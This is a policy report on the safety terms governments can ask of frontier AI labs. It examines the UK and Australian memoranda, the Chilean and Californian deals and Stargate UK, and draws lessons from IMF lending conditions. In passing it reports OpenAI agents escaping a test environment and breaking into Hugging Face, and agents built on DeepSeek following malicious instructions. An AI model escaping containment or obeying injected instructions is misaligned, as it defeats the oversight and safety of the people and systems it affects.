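# Safety Conditions in Government Deals with Frontier AI Labs: What States Can Ask For and Enforce

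## The deals governments sign with AI labs

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models. Over the past two years they have signed a growing number of agreements with national governments. These country-level deals cover access to models, their adoption in public services, infrastructure, research or safety. Many are memoranda of understanding (MoUs), which are signed statements of intent that usually have no legal force. Others are purchasing agreements or data-centre projects, which involve actual spending.

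Before giving a lab customers, land, public money or data, a government can ask for something in return, such as permission to test a model before release, prompt notice when a system causes harm, protection for children, or storage of citizens' data inside the country. Events in 2026 have made these requests more pressing. Koh's *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over alleged safety failures, according to GDA's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026) in the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio. The next day, OpenAI announced a partnership with the government of Chile.

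That partnership is part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme OpenAI launched in May 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It extends Stargate, OpenAI's project to build data centres in the United States with Oracle and SoftBank. Under the original offer, OpenAI would help a country build data centres on its own territory, supply a ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, and help raise a fund for local start-ups. The partner country would invest in the wider Stargate project. OpenAI wanted ten projects in the first phase.

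George Osborne, the former British finance minister who heads the programme, has since made a broader case to governments in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026). He argues that a gap is opening between those who make full use of AI and everyone else, and that countries that don't may fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. He may be right, but he is also selling the programme, and his argument favours signing early, when safety terms are likely to be vague.

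### What changes hands

Software is the simplest thing to trade. According to Constantin's *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (2026), Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot. The US General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, has a discount agreement with Anthropic. Government bodies get 40% off Anthropic's Claude models and pay only for what they use, with no minimum spend, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). The company estimates the saving at $1 billion and counts about 500 federal, state and local organisations among its users.

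Abu Dhabi, an emirate rather than a national government, went further in early November 2026, when it signed four agreements with OpenAI (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). The agreements cover government services, energy, investment and education (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*). The emirate also began a pilot in which AI helps with regulatory checks on food imports while officials make the final decision.

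School programmes give the same software to teachers and pupils. OpenAI's programme has a branch for schools, Education for Countries, which Singapore joined in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic reports that its national pilot in Iceland gives teachers access to Claude for preparing lessons and supporting students. Its education agreement in Rwanda included 2,000 Claude licences for educators and an AI learning companion for eight African countries.

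Data centres involve the largest commitments on both sides. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a July 2026 survey by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes how OpenAI works with governments and private partners to finance centres that can run its models inside the country. A state without capital may offer something else, as Iceland did when it traded high-quality language data for access. The survey also records OpenAI backing away from large projects in the United States, the United Kingdom and Norway, so an official who offers land and electricity should plan for the possibility that the lab withdraws.

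In research and safety cooperation, the two sides mostly exchange knowledge. The lab's usual partner is an AI safety or security institute, a government body that studies and tests AI models. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute when it opened its Tokyo office. In October 2026, Anthropic signed one with Singapore's digital ministry covering model evaluation, responsible adoption and incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). The agreement gives Singapore technical exchanges, but Anthropic's regional head of policy told reporters when it was announced that it does not include priority access to unreleased models.

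Many deals mix these things. According to Anthropic, its three-year memorandum with Rwanda, from February 2026, combines support for the health ministry, access to Claude and training for government software developers, and the earlier schools agreement. Rwanda's technology ministry (MINICT), in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, presents it as a framework for aligning the company's help with national priorities. Sofi (2026), in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government*, objected that nobody outside the two parties had to review it. No parliamentary, multilateral or civil-society procedure exists for a commercial AI partnership of this sort.

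Whether a deal with OpenAI covers software, schools or data centres, the state buys access to a model and does not own it. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that OpenAI's partner countries can adapt its models to local needs but cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems, even when the hardware is on their territory. A government that wants to know how such a model behaves under stress has to negotiate for that separately.

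### How many deals exist, and with whom

The best available count of these deals covers only OpenAI. As of June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues found public information on 18 initiatives under OpenAI for Countries. About half involved Stargate, six dealt only with education, and one, in Australia, was a computing investment outside Stargate. They counted a deal only if it explicitly belonged to OpenAI for Countries, its European version or Education for Countries. They relied on official announcements where they could. The count would miss any agreement that neither side publicised.

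Chile followed in November 2026. According to GDA, its science ministry said the programme included ten other countries, among them South Korea, the United Kingdom, Italy, Ireland, Australia and Germany. Stanford's figure is 18, but it includes six education-only initiatives, which probably account for most of the difference. Without them, the figure is twelve. Anyone quoting a total should say which kinds of deal it includes.

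Anthropic's published agreements include those with Rwanda, Australia, Singapore and Japan's safety institute, as well as the Icelandic school pilot and the American purchasing agreement. Google DeepMind signed a memorandum with the UK government in December 2025 on scientific research, public services and AI security. Google also reaches governments through its cloud business. In France, for example, a company majority-owned by the defence group Thales runs a cloud service on Google's technology, so that a French operator controls administrative access. A negotiator dealing with Google may need to establish early which part of the company is negotiating, since the cloud staff do not decide when a new model is released.

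The recent Chilean memorandum is three pages long and settles little. The ministry and OpenAI will explore using AI tools in public administration, train civil servants and support start-ups. It contains no commitment to invest, buy a minimum amount or build anything in Chile, as OpenAI said in its announcement. The first stage is free, and public bodies pay if they later decide to develop specific projects, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026).

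Chilean critics focused on data. Gael Yeomans, a member of the lower house, asked whether OpenAI would get access to the state's data, and for what purposes. Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) reported that the memorandum does not authorise access to state databases and leaves the terms for data handling and security to future contracts. The researcher Claudia López told the same outlet that those contracts could concentrate citizens' information with a single provider. Her concern is timely because, by the date of the first contract, officials will have trained on OpenAI's tools and met its staff every month, making it harder for a rival to compete.

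### Two memoranda, clause by clause

Two governments have published the full text of their agreements, so readers can check the wording against the press releases. The older text is the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), dated 21 July, between OpenAI and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

Section 1 describes a shared outlook, in which AI could transform how people live and work and the UK wants to build "sovereign AI" at home. It gives neither side a specific task. In section 2, on adoption, OpenAI and the department "will collaborate to identify opportunities" for using advanced models in government and business. This work "may include" justice, defence and security, and education technology, as well as skills workshops and "exploring" how public bodies could deploy AI in line with British safety standards.

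Section 3 covers infrastructure. OpenAI "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to the government's existing priorities, and this "may include exploring" its participation in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. Under Section 4, the section closest to safety, the two sides will collaborate to understand and reduce security risks, and this "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the UK AI Security Institute.

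The memorandum uses "will" to bind OpenAI three times, each time to collaborate or work with the government. Everything more specific follows one of five uses of "may". The memorandum specifies no deadline or sum of money, and OpenAI could meet all of its terms by attending meetings.

The closing lines describe the memorandum as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", so a separate contract would stand on its own terms. The clumsy last sentence adds that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". This most naturally means that signing did not win OpenAI a contract or take away its right to bid for one.

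The Australian Government (2026) signed its memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April 2026. Its clauses are somewhat more concrete. Clause 1.3 commits Anthropic to upholding Australia's laws and values. Any company operating in the country must already obey its laws, so the clause adds only a commitment to its values, which no official could measure. In clause 1.4, the parties "intend to cooperate", and that wording governs much of what follows.

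Clause 2.1 lists technical exchanges with safety and security bodies, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, but has no main verb of its own and gives no schedule. Clause 2.2 has Anthropic "explore opportunities" to expand in Australia and work with its universities. Under clause 3.1, the parties use Anthropic's Economic Index, which contains data on how people use Claude, to study AI's effects on mining, farming, health care and finance. In clause 3.2, Anthropic "recognises" that Australia needs more energy supply and "welcomes opportunities" to discuss planning.

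Clause 3.3 is the firmest in the document. Under it, Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's published expectations for data centres. This gives officials a separate text against which to check the company's conduct, which is more than anything in the British memorandum offers. The later clauses are looser. Clause 4.1 is about forecasting infrastructure needs. Clause 5.1, on start-ups and skills, "could include" work with two named public bodies. In clause 5.2, Anthropic "intends to take steps towards ensuring" that local industry and researchers benefit from access to its infrastructure, wording that qualifies the commitment three times. Clause 5.3, on the public service, returns to the word "explore".

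The final part describes the whole document as "a statement of intent" that is not intended to have legal effect. It also goes further on procurement than the British text. Anthropic receives no preferential treatment in government purchasing, grant programmes or regulatory decisions, the government remains free to deal with competitors, and neither side is obliged to enter any future arrangement with the other.

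That last part is good administrative practice because it protects fair competition and keeps a minister from trading away a regulator's independence. But it also makes safety commitments harder to enforce, because purchasing, grants and permits are the main things a state could grant or withhold, and the memorandum rules out using any of them. If Anthropic stopped the technical exchanges, it would lose some goodwill, but the memorandum provides for no other consequence.

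### Promises, conditions and legal duties

Clause 3.3 is a promise by Anthropic, and no benefit depends on whether Anthropic keeps it. A condition is something a lab must do to receive or keep a benefit from the state. The clause would become a condition if the government agreed by contract to pay for Claude licences, or release land for a data centre, only while Anthropic met the data-centre expectations. Lenders and subsidy-givers call the practice of tying benefits to required actions "conditionality".

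A legal duty applies to every company in its scope, whether or not the company has signed anything. For example, Meinhardt and colleagues describe how Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have promised to compensate European customers if the companies disclose data in breach of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. If the companies withdrew this promise, the GDPR would still bind them, and a regulator could still act. Legislation is slower than a deal and needs a parliament, but it also binds companies that would never have agreed to the same terms.

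Four more terms recur wherever governments attach conditions to money, and a roofing job illustrates them. A homeowner agrees to pay a builder €30,000 for a new roof. Before she pays anything, the builder must show her an insurance certificate. This is a prior action, a step that must come before any benefit. She then pays in three instalments of €10,000, called tranches, each after an inspector has looked at the work. When the inspector finds the gutters missing at the second visit, she grants a waiver by paying anyway, because rain is forecast and the builder has given her a new date. The contract also includes a clawback, which lets her recover the last €10,000 if the roof leaks within a year.

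Of the four devices, the waiver needs the closest watching. Hers is sensible, and she granted it openly, for a reason she could explain to the neighbours. But if she pays each time without looking, the inspections serve no purpose, and the builder will soon notice. Neither the British nor the Australian memorandum contains any of these devices, because neither provides a benefit to withhold or recover.

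### Three tests of a realistic condition

Demanding clauses are easy to write, but their effect on a lab's behavior depends on whether the lab would accept them, whether the state could tell if the lab broke them, and whether the state would then act.

Past agreements are the best evidence of which terms labs will accept. Labs already agree to technical exchanges with a safety institute in many deals. Priority access to unreleased models is harder to get. Singapore has years of experience in testing AI, and its sovereign wealth fund is one of Anthropic's major investors, yet Koh reports that the country does not have such access. A smaller state that asks for it will probably be refused unless it has something unusual to offer.

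Much of the wording in the published texts fails the test of observation. For example, nobody can establish whether Anthropic's models "reflect democratic values", another phrase from clause 5.3. A government whose staff have the time and skill can, however, check whether a report arrived by the agreed date or whether a data centre meets a written standard.

Governments are most likely to fail the last test themselves. More than 1,500 officers at Singapore's government technology agency use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build and maintain public digital services. Suspending a contract that large over a missed safety report would hurt the state before it hurt the company, and both sides would know it. A smaller penalty that a minister would impose, such as withholding one payment, is more useful than an unused right to terminate.

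Chile's monthly working groups with OpenAI show how a term can pass two of the tests and still be weak. OpenAI has agreed to attend, and the ministry will know at once if nobody comes. But the ministry is paying nothing at this stage and has not committed to any purchases, so OpenAI would lose very little by not attending.

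## How much bargaining power a state has

Chile's ministry had little bargaining power when it signed. Bargaining power is what a party can gain or withhold in a negotiation, given its alternatives to a deal. Wealth helps, but even a rich country has little bargaining power if the lab can get the same things elsewhere.

### Listing what each side wants

Before the first meeting, an official can work out the state's bargaining position by listing what it wants from the lab. For each item, she notes whether the state could get it from a rival lab, by waiting a year, or not at all if the talks failed. She then does the same for what the lab wants from the state. Negotiators call the result each side's "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

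Suppose a health ministry values an AI assistant at €12 million a year, and OpenAI asks for €8 million. A rival offers a weaker product, worth €10 million to the ministry, for €7 million. The ministry would gain €4 million from OpenAI's offer and €3 million from the rival's, so walking away from OpenAI would cost it only €1 million. If OpenAI spends €5 million serving the contract, it makes a €3 million profit, so it should accept safety terms costing less than that rather than lose the deal. If the rival drops out, OpenAI's limit is still €3 million, but the ministry would now lose €4 million by walking away, and OpenAI may not believe that it would.

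Most of what a state can offer a lab has no clear price, but officials can check in advance what would make each offer stronger or weaker.

| What a state can offer | Why a lab may want it | What weakens the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Steady income, and a reference for selling to other governments | The contract has no minimum spend |
| Users | People keep the tools they learn at school or work | Citizens already use the product without a deal |
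| Power and land | Data centres need both, quickly | The grid connection is years away |
| Permits | One late permit can hold up a whole site | Officials must apply planning law impartially |
| National data | Some languages and records are scarce online | Privacy law limits sharing, and the state cannot easily take data back after training |
| Testing skill | Outside experts may find faults before attackers do | Few states have the staff |
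| Political approval | It reassures investors and other governments | The minister has already announced the deal |

The lab offers investment, prestige and access to its models. It can also walk away, and it usually loses less by doing so than the state would, because it is talking to many governments at once. Political approval is the easiest of the state's offers to waste. If a minister praises a partnership on television before anyone has drafted the safety terms, the state has given its approval without getting anything in return.

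### The EU, the UK and a small state

The European Union has the strongest position, mostly because it has already legislated. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab that wants European customers has to comply whether or not it signs a deal with a government, so a member state can use its bargaining power for things the Act leaves out, though it cannot offer to waive the Act's requirements. The lab's main alternative is to delay its European launch, as Meta did with its AI assistant in June 2024. Meta launched the assistant in Europe the following March, which suggests that it considered the market worth the effort.

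Britain has a large market and unusual technical skill, but no dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement on safeguards before it legislates at home. Britain's strongest asset is the AI Security Institute. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham offers labs the institute's expertise for independent evaluation of their models. This gives labs expert criticism that they would struggle to buy elsewhere. The latest budget set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. But without a law to compel labs, the institute can test an unreleased model only if the company hands it over.

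A small state seeking access has less bargaining power, since the lab can negotiate with dozens of others. It should offer something scarce, as Iceland did with its language data, or a quick national trial that the lab can show to larger customers. It can also ask for a most-favoured-customer clause, which requires the lab to give it any better safety terms that another government later receives. The clause requires nothing of the lab on the day it signs. It only works if the small state can find out what others obtained, which is a good reason for governments to publish their agreements.

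### Stargate UK and the fear of losing investment

Ministers often hear that safety conditions will drive investment away. Stargate UK looks like a good test of that claim, because OpenAI announced a large project, stopped it seven months later and mentioned regulation at the time.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), published on 16 September, announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale. OpenAI said it would consider taking computing capacity from up to 8,000 AI processors in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 over time. The sites would include Cobalt Park in north-east England. OpenAI also called Britain one of its top five markets for paying subscribers and developers. The announcement contained no safety terms. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026), OpenAI never disclosed how much it would invest.

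The British government seems to have wanted to announce Stargate UK during Donald Trump's state visit more than the companies did. 凤凰网科技's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian investigation, cites sources who said that officials hurriedly pressed Nscale and OpenAI to agree because they needed something big to unveil. OpenAI apparently never visited a key site beforehand, according to both that summary and Stan's *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (2026). A government that must have a deal in time for a president's visit has a very poor alternative to signing.

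OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. The company said it would proceed "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

British industrial electricity prices are more than four times those in the United States, Norway, Sweden or Finland, according to The Next Web. A 100-megawatt site running all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If power cost £50 per megawatt-hour abroad and £200 in Britain, the site would pay about £131 million more each year in Britain. Grid connections also take three to eight years, while a company can build the site itself in two.

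It is harder to tell what OpenAI meant by "regulation". TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* notes that OpenAI gave no specifics. Most reporters took it to mean copyright. The government had planned to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, but retreated in March after musicians and publishers protested. Safety rules are an unlikely explanation, since Britain had no frontier-safety law and its memorandum with OpenAI was voluntary. OpenAI may have feared a future safety law, but it didn't say so.

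Some British observers doubted OpenAI's stated reasons for the pause. In Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones calls the regulatory explanation "laughable", given the rules elsewhere in Europe. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, suspects that OpenAI was cutting risk before selling shares to the public, and perhaps pressing ministers for more support. Neither man has inside knowledge of the decision, although the timing fits McCluggage's explanation. The magazine also found no planning applications for new data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park.

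Microsoft agreed in 2025 to lease capacity from Nscale at another British data centre, in Loughton, north-east of London (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions*, 2026). By the time it withdrew in October 2026, the site's grid connection had been delayed to the 2030s (Ingham, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, 2026).

Stargate UK had no safety conditions attached, so it isn't evidence that such conditions drive investment away or that they are harmless. When a minister worries that a condition will deter investment, the sensible response is to estimate what that particular condition would cost. Twenty engineers who prepare models for government testers might cost a lab £10 million a year, which is small compared with that electricity bill. A condition that delayed a major release by three months could cost far more,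 and in that case the objection deserves serious consideration.

### Washington at the table

A government that negotiates with an American lab is also dealing indirectly with the US government, which has run a programme to promote American AI abroad since April 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), groups of companies could apply until 30 June to offer complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The US government supports the packages it selects through diplomatic advocacy, easier access to federal finance and priority attention on export controls.

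A country short of capital may welcome the financing, but a single package can make it hard to replace the model without disturbing the chips and applications around it. American diplomats may also argue the seller's case to the buyer's officials. Under the announcement, applicants must explain how their proposal advances US national interests, but not how it would accommodate the buyer's own safety tests, so the buyer has to request these itself. The buyer may also be able to place a local company in the group. DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026) notes that foreign firms can join, within limits, and that a later round will accept groups formed for a particular deal, with only the layers that deal needs.

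The White House has also gained influence over who gets the newest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI had been choosing their own partners for restricted programmes, such as the one for Anthropic's cybersecurity model Mythos, but the sources said the partner lists now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary.

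If the sources are right, a lab may need someone else's approval to give a foreign ministry early access. The ministry should find out who else has to approve and write down what happens if they refuse. One fallback is access on the same day as the lab's first commercial customers.

The United States applies blunter pressure through trade. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over Canada's tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American firms. In December the United States suspended the technology agreement it had signed with Britain during the September state visit, in a dispute that included Britain's digital tax.

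None of these disputes was about testing models or reporting incidents. A contract term is probably a less tempting target than a tax, because the company has agreed to it. A government can lower the risk further by asking the same of every supplier, regardless of nationality.

### The terms labs set for governments

Labs also set conditions. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or uses that evade the law or public oversight. It does not rule out military targeting systems, but says they need closer scrutiny. The company expects to give priority to the United States and its allies, but an alliance alone is not enough. OpenAI also considers a country's democratic governance, its respect for rights and its oversight of the agencies involved.

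OpenAI may "narrow, suspend, or end" a partnership if the partner's conduct is persistently at odds with the company's principles for national security and law enforcement. A police force that depended on the product could lose it without the country's parliament having any part in the decision, though many citizens will be glad that a company refuses to help their government spy on them. A deal about schools would fall under other terms.

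A negotiator can use this text to the state's advantage. If OpenAI reserves a graduated right to narrow, suspend or end the arrangement, the state can ask for the same right, with a notice period on both sides. The state should also attach a dated copy of the principles to the contract, since OpenAI expects them to change. OpenAI writes that it should not deploy powerful AI where nobody can meaningfully oversee its use, and mentions audit logs as one possible tool, so a ministry can cite the company's own policy when it asks for such logs in a high-risk system.

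### California sues and signs

In the November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing. On 4 December, OpenAI announced a discount agreement with the state. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reports that state and local agencies pay no monthly fee per user for ChatGPT Enterprise, get 50% off usage and have no minimum purchase.

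California already had another supplier. In June, the Office of the Governor of California (2026) announced half-price access to Anthropic's Claude, with free training for staff. The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) reports that the federal government was then treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which gave the company its own reason to want the endorsement. Competition may have helped on price, but OpenAI had been offering the same terms to state and local governments across the country since September, so California seems to have received the standard offer despite its population of nearly 40 million.

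The public accounts of the agreement describe no frontier-safety terms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI* (2026), which summarises the company's announcement, covers prices, uses and ordering instructions, but not model testing or incident reports. *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants* (Faisal, 2026) also mentions encryption, administrative controls and a promise not to train models on agency data. These measures help protect information, but they don't establish whether a model is dangerous.

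Under the purchasing route, the buyer has to judge the risk. According to the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, these contracts are for low-risk office tasks. A department under the governor fills in a risk assessment and, if it judges the use to be low-risk, keeps the form in its own files. For anything riskier, it must send the form to the technology department and wait for a review. Local governments are only encouraged to assess the risk. Faisal reports that the agreement also lets agencies build OpenAI's models into their own services, including case management, where a mistake could affect someone's benefits. The contract may contain more than the announcements do, and California posts its vendor contracts on a public procurement website.

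The state had planned to ask for more. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two departments to recommend new certifications for AI vendors within 120 days. The state "may" then write them into its contracts. That deadline passed in late July, but the public accounts of OpenAI's December agreement mention no certification. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order does not tell agencies to reopen existing contracts, so a company that signs before the certifications take effect could avoid them.

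California's bargaining power was split between offices. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, and the technology department does the buying. OpenAI presumably valued an endorsement from a state that was suing it, but nothing public suggests that the buyers asked for any safety measure in return. They can still ask for one, because the deal sets no minimum purchase and agencies are free to stop ordering. This gives them the most bargaining power now, before thousands of employees depend on the product.

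The case is also some evidence against the fear that firm treatment drives labs away, because OpenAI announced the deal less than three weeks after the lawsuit. That evidence is limited, since selling software in its home state is a much smaller commitment than building a data centre abroad.

### Bargaining together and buying elsewhere

Governments can get more by negotiating jointly, because many safety measures cost a lab about the same however many customers benefit. Suppose a reporting system costs €30 million to set up and run, and each of five countries brings the lab €20 million in profit. The lab would probably refuse any one country asking alone, but it should agree if all five ask together, since their combined business brings €100 million in profit. The joint position can fail if the lab offers one country a generous discount to sign early without the condition. The group therefore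 needs to settle and publish its minimum terms before its members open separate talks.

Burnham wants to do something similar on a much larger scale. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would rest on four principles: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check developers' work; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute has given the proposal some urgency by warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace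 human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026).

So far no lab would lose anything by ignoring the Compact. It would have some force if its members agreed, for example, to buy only from companies that accept independent checks. Agreeing on that in the G20 is difficult because it includes both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on a report by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. A smaller group, like the "coalition of the willing" in its headline, could probably move faster. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and a small state that lacks testing skill could accept that offer now.

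A rival supplier strengthens any government's position, but how much depends on where the rival is based. Moving from OpenAI to Anthropic may get the buyer a better price but leaves it just as exposed to decisions in Washington. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy. These models trail the best American ones, but a ministry does not need the best model for tasks such as summarising planning applications.

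The drawback of a downloaded model is that no company has agreed to any conditions, so the state must test the model, secure it and notice its failures itself. That work can be substantial. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. An American agency has an interest in that result, and newer models may do better, so a ministry should run its own tests before relying on the finding or assuming that newer models have improved.

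A ministry's threat to switch suppliers is only as strong as its ability to do so, and the lab's sales team has probably estimated what switching would cost. The ministry can make its own rough estimate if it runs a sample of its real work through a second model every year and keeps its files in formats that both models can read.

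## When international lenders enforced their conditions

International lenders have decades of experience threatening to withhold a benefit. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, has always attached policy conditions to its loans. The World Bank, which finances development, began doing so on a large scale in the 1980s. Researchers have since studied hundreds of these programmes, so the evidence on loan conditions is far better than the evidence on conditions for frontier labs. Much of it is discouraging, because lenders with money, expertise and a clear right to refuse payment often paid even when borrowers had not met the conditions.

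### How an IMF programme works

A government usually turns to the IMF when it can no longer pay for imports or service its foreign debts. IMF staff draft a programme and negotiate it with the government, and the government sets out its commitments in a letter of intent. The Executive Board, which represents the member countries, then decides on the loan. Programmes usually last one to three years, with a review every three to six months, according to The Conversation's *Lots of IMF programmes are never completed because they're unworkable*. The IMF releases another instalment of the loan after each completed review.

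The IMF uses four main kinds of commitment, which differ mostly in what happens when a government misses one. The examples here are invented.

| Commitment | Example | If the government misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior action | Raise electricity prices before the Board meets | The Board does not approve the loan or complete the review |
| Quantitative performance criterion | Hold at least $2 billion in foreign reserves on 30 June | The tranche stops unless the Board grants a waiver |
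| Indicative target | Collect $500 million in tax by 30 June | The IMF weighs the miss when it judges the whole programme |
| Structural benchmark | Send a banking bill to parliament by September | The IMF weighs the miss in the same way, and no waiver is necessary |

Suppose this country holds only $1.9 billion on 30 June, and the banking bill is also late. The late bill need not stop the payment, but the $100 million shortfall will, unless the Board is satisfied that the programme can still succeed and grants a waiver. Without a waiver, the review stays open and the country gets no more money, which researchers call an interruption. The interruption is temporary if the government and the staff agree on measures to get the programme back on track, and permanent if they never do.

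The quantitative criteria always concern things the borrowing government controls, and someone drafting terms for a lab could follow the same rule. For example, the terms could require a lab to report any incident within three days, which it controls, but not to have no incidents, which it cannot guarantee. IMF guidelines also allow conditions on results. These let the borrower choose its own method, but it can miss a result through bad luck.

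World Bank adjustment loans had a similar structure but a different purpose. The IMF mainly wanted a country to balance its accounts, while the World Bank was paying for the reforms themselves, such as freer trade or the sale of state companies. It set some conditions before the loan and spread others over as many as three tranches. Deciding whether a country's trade had become freer took more judgement than checking its reserves on a balance sheet, which gave both sides more room to call a half-finished reform a success.

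### Selling the same reform twice

Paul Mosley, Jane Harrigan and John Toye compared the World Bank's policy lending in nine countries in their book *Aid and Power* (1991). Later writers remember the case of Kenya, whose government promised in the early 1980s to loosen state control of the grain trade. It received its loan, left most of the controls in place and later obtained more money by making much the same promise.

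Leaving a reform undone was rational for the government, because it could promise the same reform again in return for more money. A lab can also offer the same commitment more than once. Before an official gives anything in return for a commitment, she should check whether the lab has already made it to another ministry or whether the law already requires it.

Kenya also kept returning to the IMF. Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, in *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, count 13 Kenyan programmes between 1980 and 2015, roughly one every three years. Mauritania, Malawi and Senegal also had 13 each, while the average borrower had six.

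### Does the lender's effort matter?

Kenya might have been a hard case that better staff work could have rescued. Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, tested that idea on a database of 220 World Bank reform programmes. They measured success by the verdict of the Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the Bank's board and not to its managers. The evaluators assessed whether reform had really happened, rather than whether the borrower had formally met each condition, and judged that 36% of the programmes had failed.

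Dollar and Svensson had detailed figures on both the country and the Bank's own work for 182 of the loans. On the Bank's side, successful and failed loans looked much alike, with averages of 45 and 44 conditions respectively and nearly the same loan size. The countries differed more. Elected governments ran half of the successful programmes but only a third of the failed ones, and the failures had almost three times as many government crises. In their model, a newly elected government had a 95% chance of success, against about 65% for an authoritarian leader who had held power for 13 years.

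Bank staff spent 101 weeks supervising the average failed loan and 69 weeks supervising the average successful one. It's more likely that staff rushed to rescue loans already in trouble than that supervision did harm. To separate the two explanations, Dollar and Svensson looked for factors that changed how much time the Bank spent without themselves affecting reform, such as a country's population and region. They then used only the part of the staff time that these factors could explain, and found that neither preparation nor supervision had any detectable effect on reform.

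Dollar and Svensson's estimates at this last step are imprecise, so they could have missed a moderate benefit from good staff work. They also could not tell whether the loans themselves encouraged reform, because every programme in the data included a loan. The finding about domestic politics is more robust, since it held in every version of the model. They concluded that lenders should stop trying to create reforming governments and look for ones that already want to reform. For such a government, a loan with conditions can serve as a commitment device. For example, a finance minister who wants to cut a subsidy can tell an angry cabinet that the next tranche depends on the cut.

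Oliver Morrissey thought pessimists had drawn too strong a lesson from results like these. In *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality* (2002), he agreed that conditions will not produce lasting reform in a country that doesn't want it, but argued that aid has still had a useful influence on policy choices. The two positions are compatible, because a lender that cannot force a government to act may still help it decide between two policies it was already considering.

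### Why lenders pay anyway

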